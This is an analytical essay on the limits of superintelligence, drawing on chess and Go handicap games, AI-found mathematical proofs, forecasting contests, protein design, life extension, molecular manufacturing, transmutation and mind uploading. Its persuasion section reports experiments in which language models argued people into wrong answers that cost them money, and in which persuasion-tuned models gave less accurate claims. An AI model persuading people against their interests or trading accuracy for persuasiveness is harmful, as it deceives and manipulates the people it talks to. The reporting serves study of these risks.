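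The gap between chess programs' ratings and human ratings is a rough figure, because programs earn their ratings almost entirely against other programs. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, puts Stockfish 18 at 4093 for one variant of chess and 3829 for another. Carlsen's rating has hardly changed, and *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026) puts it at 2840 in March 2026.

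Ordinary games also can't measure how much better than people chess programs have become. If Stockfish scores 98 points out of 100 against Carlsen, a perfect player could score only two more. Giving the program a handicap lowers its score enough for differences in skill to be visible.

Volunteers have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, to play without some of its pieces. In November 2025, 17 players in Jerusalem with an average rating of 2166 played 31 slow games against a version that started without a rook, a disadvantage that normally decides a game between masters. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the program won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, although it played at blitz speed and handled up to 12 games at once.

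Stronger players have taken on Leela in faster games. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* records that Hikaru Nakamura, ranked second in the world in March 2026, lost 14–2 when Leela gave up a knight. Nakamura expected a rook to make more of a difference, but he lost the match at those odds too, 9.5–4.5. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports another grandmaster's results, those of Awonder Liang. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead when Leela gave up its queen for only a knight. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong won it.

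| What Leela gave up | Opponents | Time for each human player | Games | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 17 players averaging 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 31 | 71% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 59 | 75% |
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | 16 | 88% |
| Knight | Liang | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 14 | 68% |
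| Queen for a knight | Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 34 | 41% |

So skill can make up for a lot of missing material, but how much depends on how long the opponent has to think. Kaufman estimates that with a rook missing, Leela plays about 600 rating points better in blitz than in slow games. Liang won none of his ten three-minute games, but won one and drew three of the other four. Kaufman thinks that in slow games, Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 when Leela gives up a rook, and about 2600 when it gives up a knight. By the formula above, Carlsen would then score about 80% against Leela in a slow match with an extra knight.

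Kaufman helps develop these programs, and many of their roughly one million online games were casual. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of such games, suggests that the figures may overstate Leela's strength. The Jerusalem games are better evidence, because the players were competing for prize money and mostly played at physical boards with plenty of time.

In those games Leela kept the position as complicated as it could until its opponent overlooked something. Nobody beat it with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with accuracies of 90–92%. The players who won usually simplified the game. Leela's special training also helped, because these versions assume a strong opponent who sometimes makes mistakes. A program that assumes perfect replies rates a position without a rook as lost and has no basis for choosing between losing moves. Part of the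 benefit of extra ability is therefore a better understanding of how people make mistakes.

### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and each tries to surround more territory. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. Professionals used to wonder how many they would need for an even match against a perfect player, whom they called the God of Go. Go Seigen and Lee Sedol, two of the greatest players in history, both answered two, according to Go Magic's *Chapter 1*. *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength*, a discussion that includes BobMyers (2005), quotes a book that put God three ranks above the top professionals and mentioned one professional who reportedly wouldn't bet his life on a game with fewer than four stones.

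In 2008 the program MoGo beat a professional, but only with a nine-stone head start. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 on even terms. In January 2018 Tencent's program Fine Art gave the champion Ke Jie two stones and still won in 77 moves. The International Go Federation's *Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones handicap* reports that the program won 30 of 34 such games against professionals. Two stones were not enough for most professionals, even against a program that nobody believes played perfectly.

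The best recent test came in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, received a two-stone handicap in three games against the program KataGo. He lost the first and won the other two, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports. Some analysts had thought he might need as many as six stones. The conditions favoured Shin, who had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

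Three games are also too few to settle much, since a player with only a 30% chance of winning each game would win at least two of them about a fifth of the time. Shin had never beaten a program of similar strength in practice, even with two stones, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. He said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of doing so consistently.

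The scores give a better idea of how much room there was for improvement. Two stones are worth roughly 18 points of territory, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points, so KataGo recovered about 14 points over nearly 150 of Shin's moves. On average, each of those moves was only about a tenth of a point worse than KataGo's, but that is enough to make defeat almost certain in an even game.

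Shin won partly by leaving fewer chances for error. Early in the second game he followed a known sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board. The same approach had worked in Jerusalem. A player who starts with more resources can try to make the contest too simple for the opponent's extra skill to matter.

Programs have improved since 2018, but the best human still has a chance against them with a two-stone handicap. This suggests that perfect play is not many stones stronger than today's programs. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people have improved too. The professional Park Jung-sang told The Korea Times that without ten years of learning from AI, even three stones would have been difficult for a human player. Also, a program trained on people's typical mistakes might be able to give a larger handicap than a perfect player could. One contributor to a forum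 thread, *3 stones handicap against AI* (2019), guessed that professionals might need four stones against a perfect player and six against one that exploits their mistakes.

### Mathematics

Early gains in mathematics were much more modest. In 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tested AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

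About 15 months later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for some 90 years. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The agents proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and found the proof 88 hours after the first of them started. Writing the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours.

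If all 10,000 agents worked for the whole 88 hours, they worked 880,000 hours in total, about as many as 440 people work in a year. The agents wrote around 130 billion tokens (word fragments), or 13 million each. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. If the cost of a fixed task falls to a quarter each year, as Genewein and colleagues expect, a $4 million run would cost about $4 in ten years.

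The agents started from a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed for building a flow with infinite speed out of an endless series of well-behaved layers. Their version needed an outside force that wasn't smooth, and the agents removed that defect. OpenAI's staff also combined the most useful ideas from different groups of agents and passed them on. OpenAI began the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which was a hint that such problems could now be solved.

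In August, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude failed but improved a related result, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge chose the approach, but Claude's command of some of the mathematics exceeded his.

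On the same day another mathematician announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI. Experts are still working through it. If it is correct, an exceptional person could also solve the problem, and Claude's advantage may have been mainly speed.

Limited ability seems to have held machines back in mathematics. As the models improved, results arrived within months, including the proofs that VP ≠ VNP and the faster algorithm for 3SUM. External constraints caused little delay, since volunteers checked the Riemann proof in a day. Nobody knows how far this progress is from its limit.

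The agents went past the frontier of mathematics mostly by thinking, as mathematicians do, which is a problem for one of Lee's predictions. In 2023 he suspected that AI would level off near human performance on many tasks because it would run out of human knowledge to learn from. He argued that a student who has mastered physics from 20 textbooks would not become superhuman by reading 200. His argument is stronger for work that requires trial and error in the physical world.

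The new theorems have also given most people very little so far. Quanta Magazine points out that the Navier–Stokes result has no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids consist of molecules. Even mathematicians have received only part of what they wanted. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* observes that many AI proofs are too long for people to digest. No human yet fully understands the Riemann proof, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard notes in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so people now know that the hypothesis is true but not yet why.

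### Forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that chance limits performance in both fields and that people are already close to that limit.

A simple calculation shows what such a limit looks like. Suppose an event has a probability p, given everything anyone could know, and a forecaster announces a probability q. On the Good Judgment Project's scale, where 0 is perfect, the average score is

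2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p)

A forecaster can eliminate the error that comes from giving the wrong probability, but not the error that comes from the event's own uncertainty. If the true probability is 70%, the best possible average score is 0.42, and someone who says 60% averages 0.44 (lower is better). Greater ability would barely improve that score.

But p depends on what the forecaster can find out. An election that looks like a 70% chance from the published polls may look like a 90% chance to someone who notices that the polls have missed a group of voters. The lowest possible average is then 0.18. The superforecasters scored 0.07, so many questions in their tournament were quite predictable, and a perfect forecaster could have improved on their score by only 0.07. Forecasts of events several years away may have much more room to improve, since even good forecasters do little better than chance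 on them, but perhaps nobody can do better.

AI systems have recently caught up with human forecasters. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to both people and machines (AFP, 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). No AI had won it before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, down from 20 points a year earlier.

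Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since a team of trained people can still match the best machines. Their explanation is less certain. If people were close to the limit, machines would catch up and then stay level. Two rounds with a gap near zero fit that explanation, but they fit equally well if machines are about to overtake people. A few more rounds should help to show which is right. If machines lead by 10 or 20 points in 2027, people were not near the limit, whereas several more ties would suggest that the questions themselves limit how well either side can do.

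### Persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports the largest persuasion experiment of 2025. The experiment measured how far the opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain moved when they discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Using ten times as much computing to train a model added only about 1.6 percentage points to its effect. Training a model specifically to persuade, or instructing it to use plenty of facts and evidence, made more difference than scale did.

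If that trend continued, a model with a million times the computing power would add less than ten points. But the trend comes from models much weaker than today's, and from single conversations with strangers. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a benevolent system would have to give up some of that persuasiveness.

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) reports a smaller experiment, which paid people for correct quiz answers while either Claude or a human argued for a right or a wrong answer. Quiz takers followed Claude's suggestion about 68% of the time and a human's about 60%. Claude was also more persuasive than the humans when arguing for wrong answers, which cost the quiz takers money.

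That is a mild case of persuading people against their own interests, but it doesn't refute the prediction. The human persuaders had a financial incentive but no special training, and the quiz takers had very little to lose. Changing someone's answer in a quiz is far easier than getting them to sell their house. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions, and a change in opinion often doesn't change what people do.

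In *The Three AI Pills*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz finds it incomprehensible that anyone expects advanced AI to remain relatively unpersuasive. He argues that it could combine the skills of many different people, think faster than any of them and notice every small reaction. If a human face helps, it could tell someone what to say through an earpiece. He adds that people often confuse having an upper limit with being near it. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the best human persuaders as the limit, but it doesn't establish how far above them the limit is. He and Dean Ball disagree, for instance, about whether a superpersuasive AI could get a high-speed railway built in California.

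In these experiments, the listeners probably limited the results more than the models did. People have opinions, friends and interests that one conversation does not change. A persuader with months to work and some control over the setting might do much better, but nobody has tested that on a large scale.

### Protein design

Proteins that bind tightly to a chosen target are useful as drugs and laboratory tools, and specialised programs usually design them. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could also design them by reasoning and writing code. Specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found signs of binding for all five targets, and about 11% of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026).

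This shows how broad the abilities of general models have become, but it isn't a record. Watson and colleagues (2023) introduced the specialised program RFdiffusion and reported a 19% success rate, though on different targets. The older methods they compared it with had succeeded about one-hundredth as often.

A laboratory can find a design that works even if most designs fail. If each design has an 11% chance, the probability that at least one of n designs binds is 1 − 0.89ⁿ, which reaches 90% at 20 designs. At a success rate of 0.1%, reaching the same probability would take about 2,300 designs. Better design has therefore already eliminated most of the testing, and a perfect designer would only reduce it from 20 tests to one. Since a laboratory can run 20 tests side by side, that reduction might save hardly any time.

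Here the solver still has room to improve, because most of the designs fail. But the speed of progress also depends largely on work outside the solver. Someone has to make the protein, measure whether it binds, and then find out whether it is safe and treats the disease. An 11% success rate at binding doesn't measure how many designs would pass those later tests.

Lee made a similar point to Nick Bostrom, using the example of Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials in his search for a light-bulb filament. Bostrom replied that a more intelligent designer could choose structures that tolerate uncertainty, as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them. Progress in protein design partly supports Bostrom, since better methods have greatly reduced the number of failures, but today's designers still need laboratory tests to find out which designs fail.

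### From these results to a superintelligence

When machines catch up with the best people at a task, that is only weak evidence of how close people are to the limit of what is possible. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by only 3½–2½ in 1997, but programs now beat masters even when starting without a rook. In Go, by contrast, programs gained a lead worth about two stones soon after overtaking people and may not have extended it very far.

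Success in one field also doesn't guarantee success in another. Lee's colleagues at Understanding AI suggest that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. This possibility matters a great deal to forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive, but less to claims about what it could do. A superintelligence would by definition also plan better than people, though it's uncertain how much that would improve the wedding.

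The choice of cases probably makes the returns to ability look larger than they are. People organise contests and benchmarks in fields where they can score answers quickly, and machines also improve fastest in those fields. A treatment meant to extend human life by 20 years cannot be scored quickly.

Games can also make the returns to ability look smaller, because their rules forbid most of the ways an able person would deal with a disadvantage. A chess player without a rook can't buy another one, ask for more time or persuade the opponent to play something else. If a disease resists one drug, though, a doctor can look for another drug, try to prevent the disease or find ways for patients to live with it. A superintelligence would have far more of these alternatives than Leela has moves, though each would have its own obstacles.

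None of these machines has competed against tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, the comparison used in the definition of superintelligence. The 10,000 agents that solved Navier–Stokes outdid the mathematicians who had tried before them, but 20,000 people had never worked on the problem together. The largest human team in the contests described here was a group of ten professional forecasters, whose contest ended in a draw.

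## Five specific claims examined

We can't test claims about curing old age or reviving the dead in a tournament, so they have to rest on other evidence. We ask the same five questions about five of the best-known claims. Does physics allow the result? Does anything in nature or the laboratory already achieve it (an existence proof)? What is the shortest plausible time to achieve it after a superintelligence exists? What resources and permissions would it take? And how sure can anyone be?

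### Ending or slowing ageing

Physics doesn't rule out much longer human lives. A living body takes in energy and can use it to replace worn parts, and every person comes from an unbroken line of cells that goes back more than three billion years. Bowhead whales can live for over 200 years, and the yearly risk of death in naked mole-rats hardly seems to rise with age. The bowhead's lifespan shows that a mammal can live for two centuries, but a bowhead has a whale's genes from conception, so we still don't know whether any treatment could make an adult human live that long.

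Experiments on animals are more relevant. Silencing a single gene nearly doubled the lifespan of a worm, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*. The gains in mammals are smaller. Mice that can't respond to growth hormone live up to about 50% longer than normal ones, though they carry the mutation from birth. The drug rapamycin has lengthened the median lifespan of mice by about a quarter. Two American teams restricted the food of rhesus monkeys for decades, and only one found that the monkeys lived longer.

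Cellular reprogramming is a more ambitious approach. Proteins called Yamanaka factors can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell, and researchers hope that a brief dose will make a cell younger while leaving its type unchanged, so that a nerve cell, for example, stays a nerve cell. Cano Macip and colleagues (2024) gave three of the factors to mice aged 124 weeks. The mice's median remaining life more than doubled, from 8.9 weeks to 18.5, but their total lifespan rose by only about 7%.

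In 2025 OpenAI and the start-up Retro Biosciences used AI to redesign the factors, and the new versions raised markers of reprogramming more than 50-fold in laboratory cells, according to International Business Times' *Can AI Help Reverse Aging?* Tests in people have only just begun. In April 2026 an ophthalmologist in California injected a reprogramming treatment called ER-100 into the eye of a man with glaucoma, as National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, by the cancer biologist A. M. Shorrocks and others, questions whether reprogramming could let people live as long as they like. Cells that are reprogrammed too far can form tumours, so a treatment for the whole body would have to rejuvenate trillions of cells without taking them too far back.

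To see how much would have to change, suppose an adult's yearly risk of death is 0.07% at age 30. That risk doubles about every eight years. The table shows the age that half of people would reach after various improvements.

| Change from age 30 onwards | Half of people live past |
|---|---|
| None | 82 |
| Half the risk of death at every age | 89 |
| A tenth of the risk at every age | 108 |
| Ageing at half speed (risk doubles every 16 years) | 117 |
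| Ageing at a third of the speed (every 24 years) | 147 |
| No further ageing | 1,020 |

Curing diseases one by one would extend life only modestly. The risk of death doubles with every eight years of age, so halving every risk delays death by only eight years. Reaching 147 this way would require cutting every risk about 300-fold. Slowing the underlying aging process to a third of its speed would have the same effect.

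This matters for Amodei's forecast that powerful AI could double the human lifespan to 150 within five to ten years. He argues that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so another doubling would be "on trend" for his compressed century. At Davos in January 2025, he made it clearer that the forecast depends on ordinary science being capable of doubling lifespans within 100 years, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* reports. But much of the twentieth-century gain came from preventing deaths among children and young adults, and such deaths are now rare in rich countries. Amodei admits that slowing ageing needs different methods, but he still relies on the trend.

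Life expectancy gains have also slowed markedly since 1990 in the places where people live longest, according to a study by the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues described in *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* At present death rates, about 5% of girls and 2% of boys born in those places would reach 100. *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024) reports that maximum lifespan did not change between 1990 and 2019. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, still has the longest verified lifespan.

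Olshansky and colleagues call radical life extension in this century implausible. The longevity advocate Aubrey de Grey replied that their data show only what happens without a breakthrough against ageing, and give no reason to think a breakthrough implausible. That seems right, and Olshansky and colleagues themselves write that their limits are not brick walls. Earlier predictions of limits also have a poor record. According to *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, many experts in the 1960s thought that death rates had little further to fall, but then treatment of heart disease improved. The demographic data are strong evidence against a doubling by present methods, but they are almost no guide to what a superintelligence could do.

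Alex Zhavoronkov, co-CEO of Insilico, which uses AI to develop drugs, is sceptical for a different reason. He called the idea that doubled lifespans are close "absolute nonsense" in an interview with Negrin Ochoa (2026), *Insilico’s Co-CEO Has Big Hopes That Its AI-Discovered Fibrosis Drug Can Reverse*. He points out that no drug has ever been clinically proven to extend life. Insilico's lung drug, rentosertib, lowered patients' "biological age", which software estimates from proteins in the blood, by as much as six years. But the analysis covered only 42 patients, and Zhavoronkov expects that proving an effect on ageing would take a decade.

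How long a trial must run depends on the claim. About 5% of 80-year-olds die each year. If 10,000 of them took a treatment that gave them a 30-year-old's risk of death, about seven would die in the first year instead of 500, a difference that would be obvious without statistical analysis. A treatment that halves the speed of ageing is much harder to detect because it doesn't lower anyone's risk immediately. After eight years, the untreated group's risk would have doubled, while the treated group's would have risen by 41%. It would take 70 years to see whether those 80-year-olds reached 150. Amodei concedes in a footnote that we might double the human lifespan within the five to ten years he forecasts without yet knowing it.

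He thinks a reliable early measure of ageing would help most. It must be a measure that a drug can't improve without also improving health, and researchers can only confirm that by waiting to see who dies. *From snake oil to biohacking* (Bozrova, 2026) reports that the American research agency ARPA-H committed $144 million in March 2026 to developing such measures and testing drugs that slow ageing.

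Patients may not need a complete treatment for aging all at once. In *Escape Velocity* (2004), de Grey argued that modest success tends to lead to much larger advances, when several leading biologists expected medicine to add only about 30% to human lifespan. If a 60-year-old with 25 years left receives a treatment that adds another 20, researchers have 45 years to find the next one. People reach "escape velocity" when each year of research adds more than a year to the time they have left. The idea is coherent, but it assumes that later kinds of damage are no harder to repair than earlier ones.

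A benevolent superintelligence could very probably slow human ageing. It might show a large fall in old people's death rates within ten years, if enough volunteers came forward and regulators allowed the trials. Stopping ageing altogether is less certain, since nobody has done it in a mammal. Even then, deaths from ageing would become rare only after treatment had reached billions of people, which *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity* rightly treats as a separate question.

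### Manufacture atom by atom

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed general molecular manufacturing in the 1980s and set out the details in *Nanosystems* (1992). In his design, a tiny arm holds a molecular tool with a reactive fragment at its tip, such as a pair of carbon atoms, and presses the fragment against a chosen point on the workpiece. The fragment bonds more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool, so it stays there when the arm pulls away. Another part of the machine then reloads the tool. By repeating this with various tools, the machine could build stiff, precise objects out of materials like diamond.

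A single arm that places a million atoms a second would need 1.6 trillion years to build a kilogram of diamond, which contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. Finishing within an hour would require about 14 million billion arms. If an arm consists of a billion atoms, it can build a copy of itself in 17 minutes, and 54 doublings would produce enough arms in about 15 hours. Drexler later argued that fixed machines in a factory could achieve the same growth without any free-roaming device that copies itself.

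Living cells show that programmable manufacturing with molecules is possible. A ribosome joins amino acids in the order specified by a strand of RNA, at up to about 20 a second in bacteria. Ribosomes also make the proteins for new ribosomes, and a bacterium can copy itself in 20 minutes. But ribosomes work in water and make only chains of amino acids, which then fold up, and no cell makes a diamond gear or a computer chip.

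The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, made two objections to the proposal in Scientific American in 2001. The first was that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms as well as the two that bond, and there isn't room for enough "fingers" to control them all. The second was that the atom being moved would stick to the finger and not come off.

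Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes bring reactive molecules together in the right position without gripping each atom, and his machines would do likewise. The stickiness can be put in numbers. If a fragment's energy is lower on the workpiece than on the tool by ΔE, the chance that it stays on the tool at equilibrium is about

e^(−ΔE/kT)

with k and T as in Landauer's limit. At room temperature, a difference of 0.9 electronvolts makes this one in 10¹⁵. That is about a quarter of the energy of a bond between two carbon atoms, so suitable tools could exist.

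Smalley made a different argument in an exchange that Chemical & Engineering News published in 2003. He argued that if the machines worked like enzymes, they would need water and could make only the sorts of things living cells make. Drexler answered that a reaction doesn't need a solvent and that mechanical positioning could guide it instead. Smalley still thought simple mechanical motion could not control chemistry so precisely.

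Smalley's argument about fingers doesn't apply to the design Drexler proposed, but Smalley was right to ask for the actual reactions. An experiment from the same year supports Drexler on the principle. Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, by mechanical force alone and without water. But one reaction on cold silicon is far from a set of tools that can build almost anything. In a 2006 review, the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such systems could perform, how fast, or with how many errors.

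"Almost anything" is also too broad. A structure has to be stable, both when finished and at every stage of assembly. The machine can rearrange atoms but can't turn one element into another, so making a gold ring would still require gold.

The timing is very uncertain. Dean Ball rejects the idea that an AI could go from today's knowledge to complete mastery of molecular engineering overnight, and says he would support banning advanced AI if he believed it. Zvi Mowshowitz doesn't know whether a superintelligence could succeed by simulation alone or would need a series of experiments. It would surely need some experiments, if only to build each generation of tools with the previous one. But faster thinking should help more here than with ageing, because the experiments take seconds rather than years and need no patients, and computers can already simulate reactions among a few dozen atoms quite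 accurately. The first useful tools might take only a few years, though nobody has a good way to estimate this. A benevolent system would presumably refuse to make some products, such as weapons, and ask for public consent before building factories that can copy themselves.

### Turning lead into gold

In 2026 Mowshowitz quoted a commentator who wrote that however good an AI's output is, it "cannot turn lead into gold". The writer Ramez Naam said the remark was correct overall. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that turning lead into gold is entirely feasible.

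Physicists have turned lead into gold. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79. In the Large Hadron Collider, two lead nuclei sometimes narrowly miss each other at almost the speed of light, and the pulse of electromagnetic energy between them can knock three protons out of one. CERN's *ALICE detects the transformation of lead into gold at the LHC* (2025) reports that the collider's four main experiments made about 86 billion gold nuclei this way between 2015 and 2018. Together they weighed 29 trillionths of a gram, and each one hit the equipment and broke apart almost immediately. The ALICE experiment now produces at most 89,000 gold nuclei a second, and at that rate making a gram would take about a billion years.

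Decades earlier, researchers working with the chemist Glenn Seaborg had already found gold among the products when they bombarded lead, according to Discover's *Turning lead into gold*. Scientific American recounts that the group also made gold from bismuth in 1980, and that Seaborg put the cost at over a quadrillion dollars an ounce. That was more than a trillion times the market price.

So people have achieved the result, but it costs more than the gold is worth. A better method might close much of that gap, although it starts from mercury. Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi (2025), in *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons*, simulated a fusion power plant lined with mercury-198. A fast neutron from the fusion reaction knocks a neutron out of the mercury nucleus, leaving mercury-197, half of which decays into ordinary gold within 64 hours. The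 simulated plant makes about two tonnes of gold a year for each gigawatt of heat.

At $175,000 a kilogram, two tonnes of gold are worth $350 million. Rutkowski and colleagues estimate that the same plant would sell $175 million of electricity, so the gold could triple its revenue. *Self-subsidizing Mercury Remediation with Fusion Reactors* (Parisi and Azad, 2026) reports the same result. All of these researchers work for the company that proposes the method, and nobody has built a fusion power plant. The first load of enriched mercury might cost over a billion dollars. The gold would be slightly radioactive and, unless the operators purified the mercury further, would need to be stored for 14 to 18 years before it could be treated as ordinary gold. Plants totaling 500 gigawatts would add about 1,000 tonnes a year to the roughly 3,600 tonnes that mines produce worldwide, which would probably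 lower the price.

A superintelligence could help build the reactors and make the enrichment cheaper, but nothing suggests that it would find a cheap way to start from lead. The commentator could safely have claimed that no AI will soon make a profit by turning lead into gold.

### Reviving the dead

Doctors already revive some people whose hearts have stopped. In 1999 Anna Bågenholm fell through ice while skiing in Norway and spent 80 minutes trapped in freezing water. Her body cooled to 13.7 °C and her heart stopped, but she recovered almost fully because the cold had protected the structure of her brain. Which patients count as dead depends partly on what doctors can repair, and a superintelligence could presumably repair more.

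Cryonics companies hope to extend this by decades or centuries. They replace a dead person's blood with a kind of antifreeze and cool the body until its tissues become glassy, ideally without forming ice. In 2023 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported storing rat kidneys in this state for up to 100 days, then warming and transplanting them successfully. Nobody has done the same with a mammal's whole brain. In 2018 a company won a prize for preserving a pig's brain so well that its connections looked intact under an electron microscope, but the chemical it used would kill any living animal. Reviving a person preserved in that way would require repairing the brain molecule by molecule, or scanning it and running a copy.

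Physics doesn't obviously forbid reviving a cryonics patient, provided that the preserved structure still contains the person's memories and character. These may be lost, especially if the brain spent hours without blood before cooling began. Molecular repair or brain scanning would also have to be developed first, so a few decades seems an optimistic minimum. Someone has to keep the body cold throughout, and several of the first cryonics patients thawed in the 1970s when the money ran out. The patient can only give consent in advance.

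The case is different for people who were buried or cremated long ago. A superintelligence could read their letters and study their descendants' DNA, but most of the information is gone. Suppose that only a millionth of the brain's roughly 10¹⁵ bits of storage, or a billion bits, makes someone the particular person they are. Even a diarist who left a million words would have recorded only about ten million bits, or 1% of that. About 2 to the power of 990 million different minds could then have written the same diary.

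Knowing how people generally think would eliminate most of these candidates, but it wouldn't reveal what the diarist saw from a window one morning and never mentioned. The laws of physics may preserve every detail of the past in some form, but in practice the details have dispersed into the surroundings as heat, and part of that heat has left the Earth as radiation, which nothing can overtake. A superintelligence could create somebody who writes like the diarist and remembers everything in the diary, but it would have to invent the other memories, and nobody could check them.

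### Greater intelligence and copied minds

Some people are much better at mathematics or languages than others, so a human brain can be cleverer than average. It is harder to say how far anyone can improve an existing brain. Each extra year of school seems to raise IQ by one to five points, and drugs such as caffeine and modafinil slightly improve alertness. Amodei thinks it is probably possible to improve cognitive functions across the board, and that many more such drugs remain to be discovered. Choosing among embryos for genes linked to intelligence wouldn't raise anyone's intelligence, because it changes who is born.

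Modest improvements could arrive within the five to ten years he allows for most of medicine, subject to the usual trials. Making an average adult as able as the best mathematicians would presumably mean altering billions of connections without damaging what they already store. Nothing in physics rules that out, but nobody has come close to doing it, even in a mouse.

Copying a mind into a computer, or whole brain emulation, has three stages: preserving and scanning the brain in enough detail, working out from the scan how each part behaves, and simulating all the parts together. Scanning has advanced most. In 2024 a team published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. In the same year Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, producing 1.4 petabytes of data. At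 that rate, the whole brain, at about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, would need roughly 1.7 million petabytes.

Better machines would deal with the size of the task, but the second stage is less well understood. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with only 302 neurons in 1986, and for nearly 40 years nobody managed to reproduce all of its behaviour from the map. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but not how strongly each connection acts or how it changes as the animal learns. A superintelligence might infer much of this from the shapes and chemistry of the cells, though experiments on living brains would probably still be necessary. Amodei considers uploading almost certainly possible in principle and expects it to take longer than ten years even with powerful AI.

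Even if uploading works, philosophers disagree about whether the upload is the same person. If the scanner leaves the original brain unharmed, two people wake up with the same memories. They are in different places and may die on different days, so they can't be the same person, and neither could tell from memory alone whether they were the original or the upload. Derek Parfit concluded in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters. On that view, a future mind with your memories, character and intentions gives you everything worth wanting in survival. Others, such as Eric Olson, hold that a person is a living animal, in which case a scan that destroys the brain kills the person and the upload is only a very good imitation.

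People often argue that a person would survive uploading by imagining that their neurons are replaced one at a time with artificial ones. No single replacement seems to end the person's life, so, the argument goes, the person must still be there at the end. But Parfit described a similar series in which surgeons gradually give you somebody else's memories, character and body. No single step seems fatal there either, yet together the steps add up to a large change. No experiment could settle whether the person survives, since an upload would sincerely report having survived either way.

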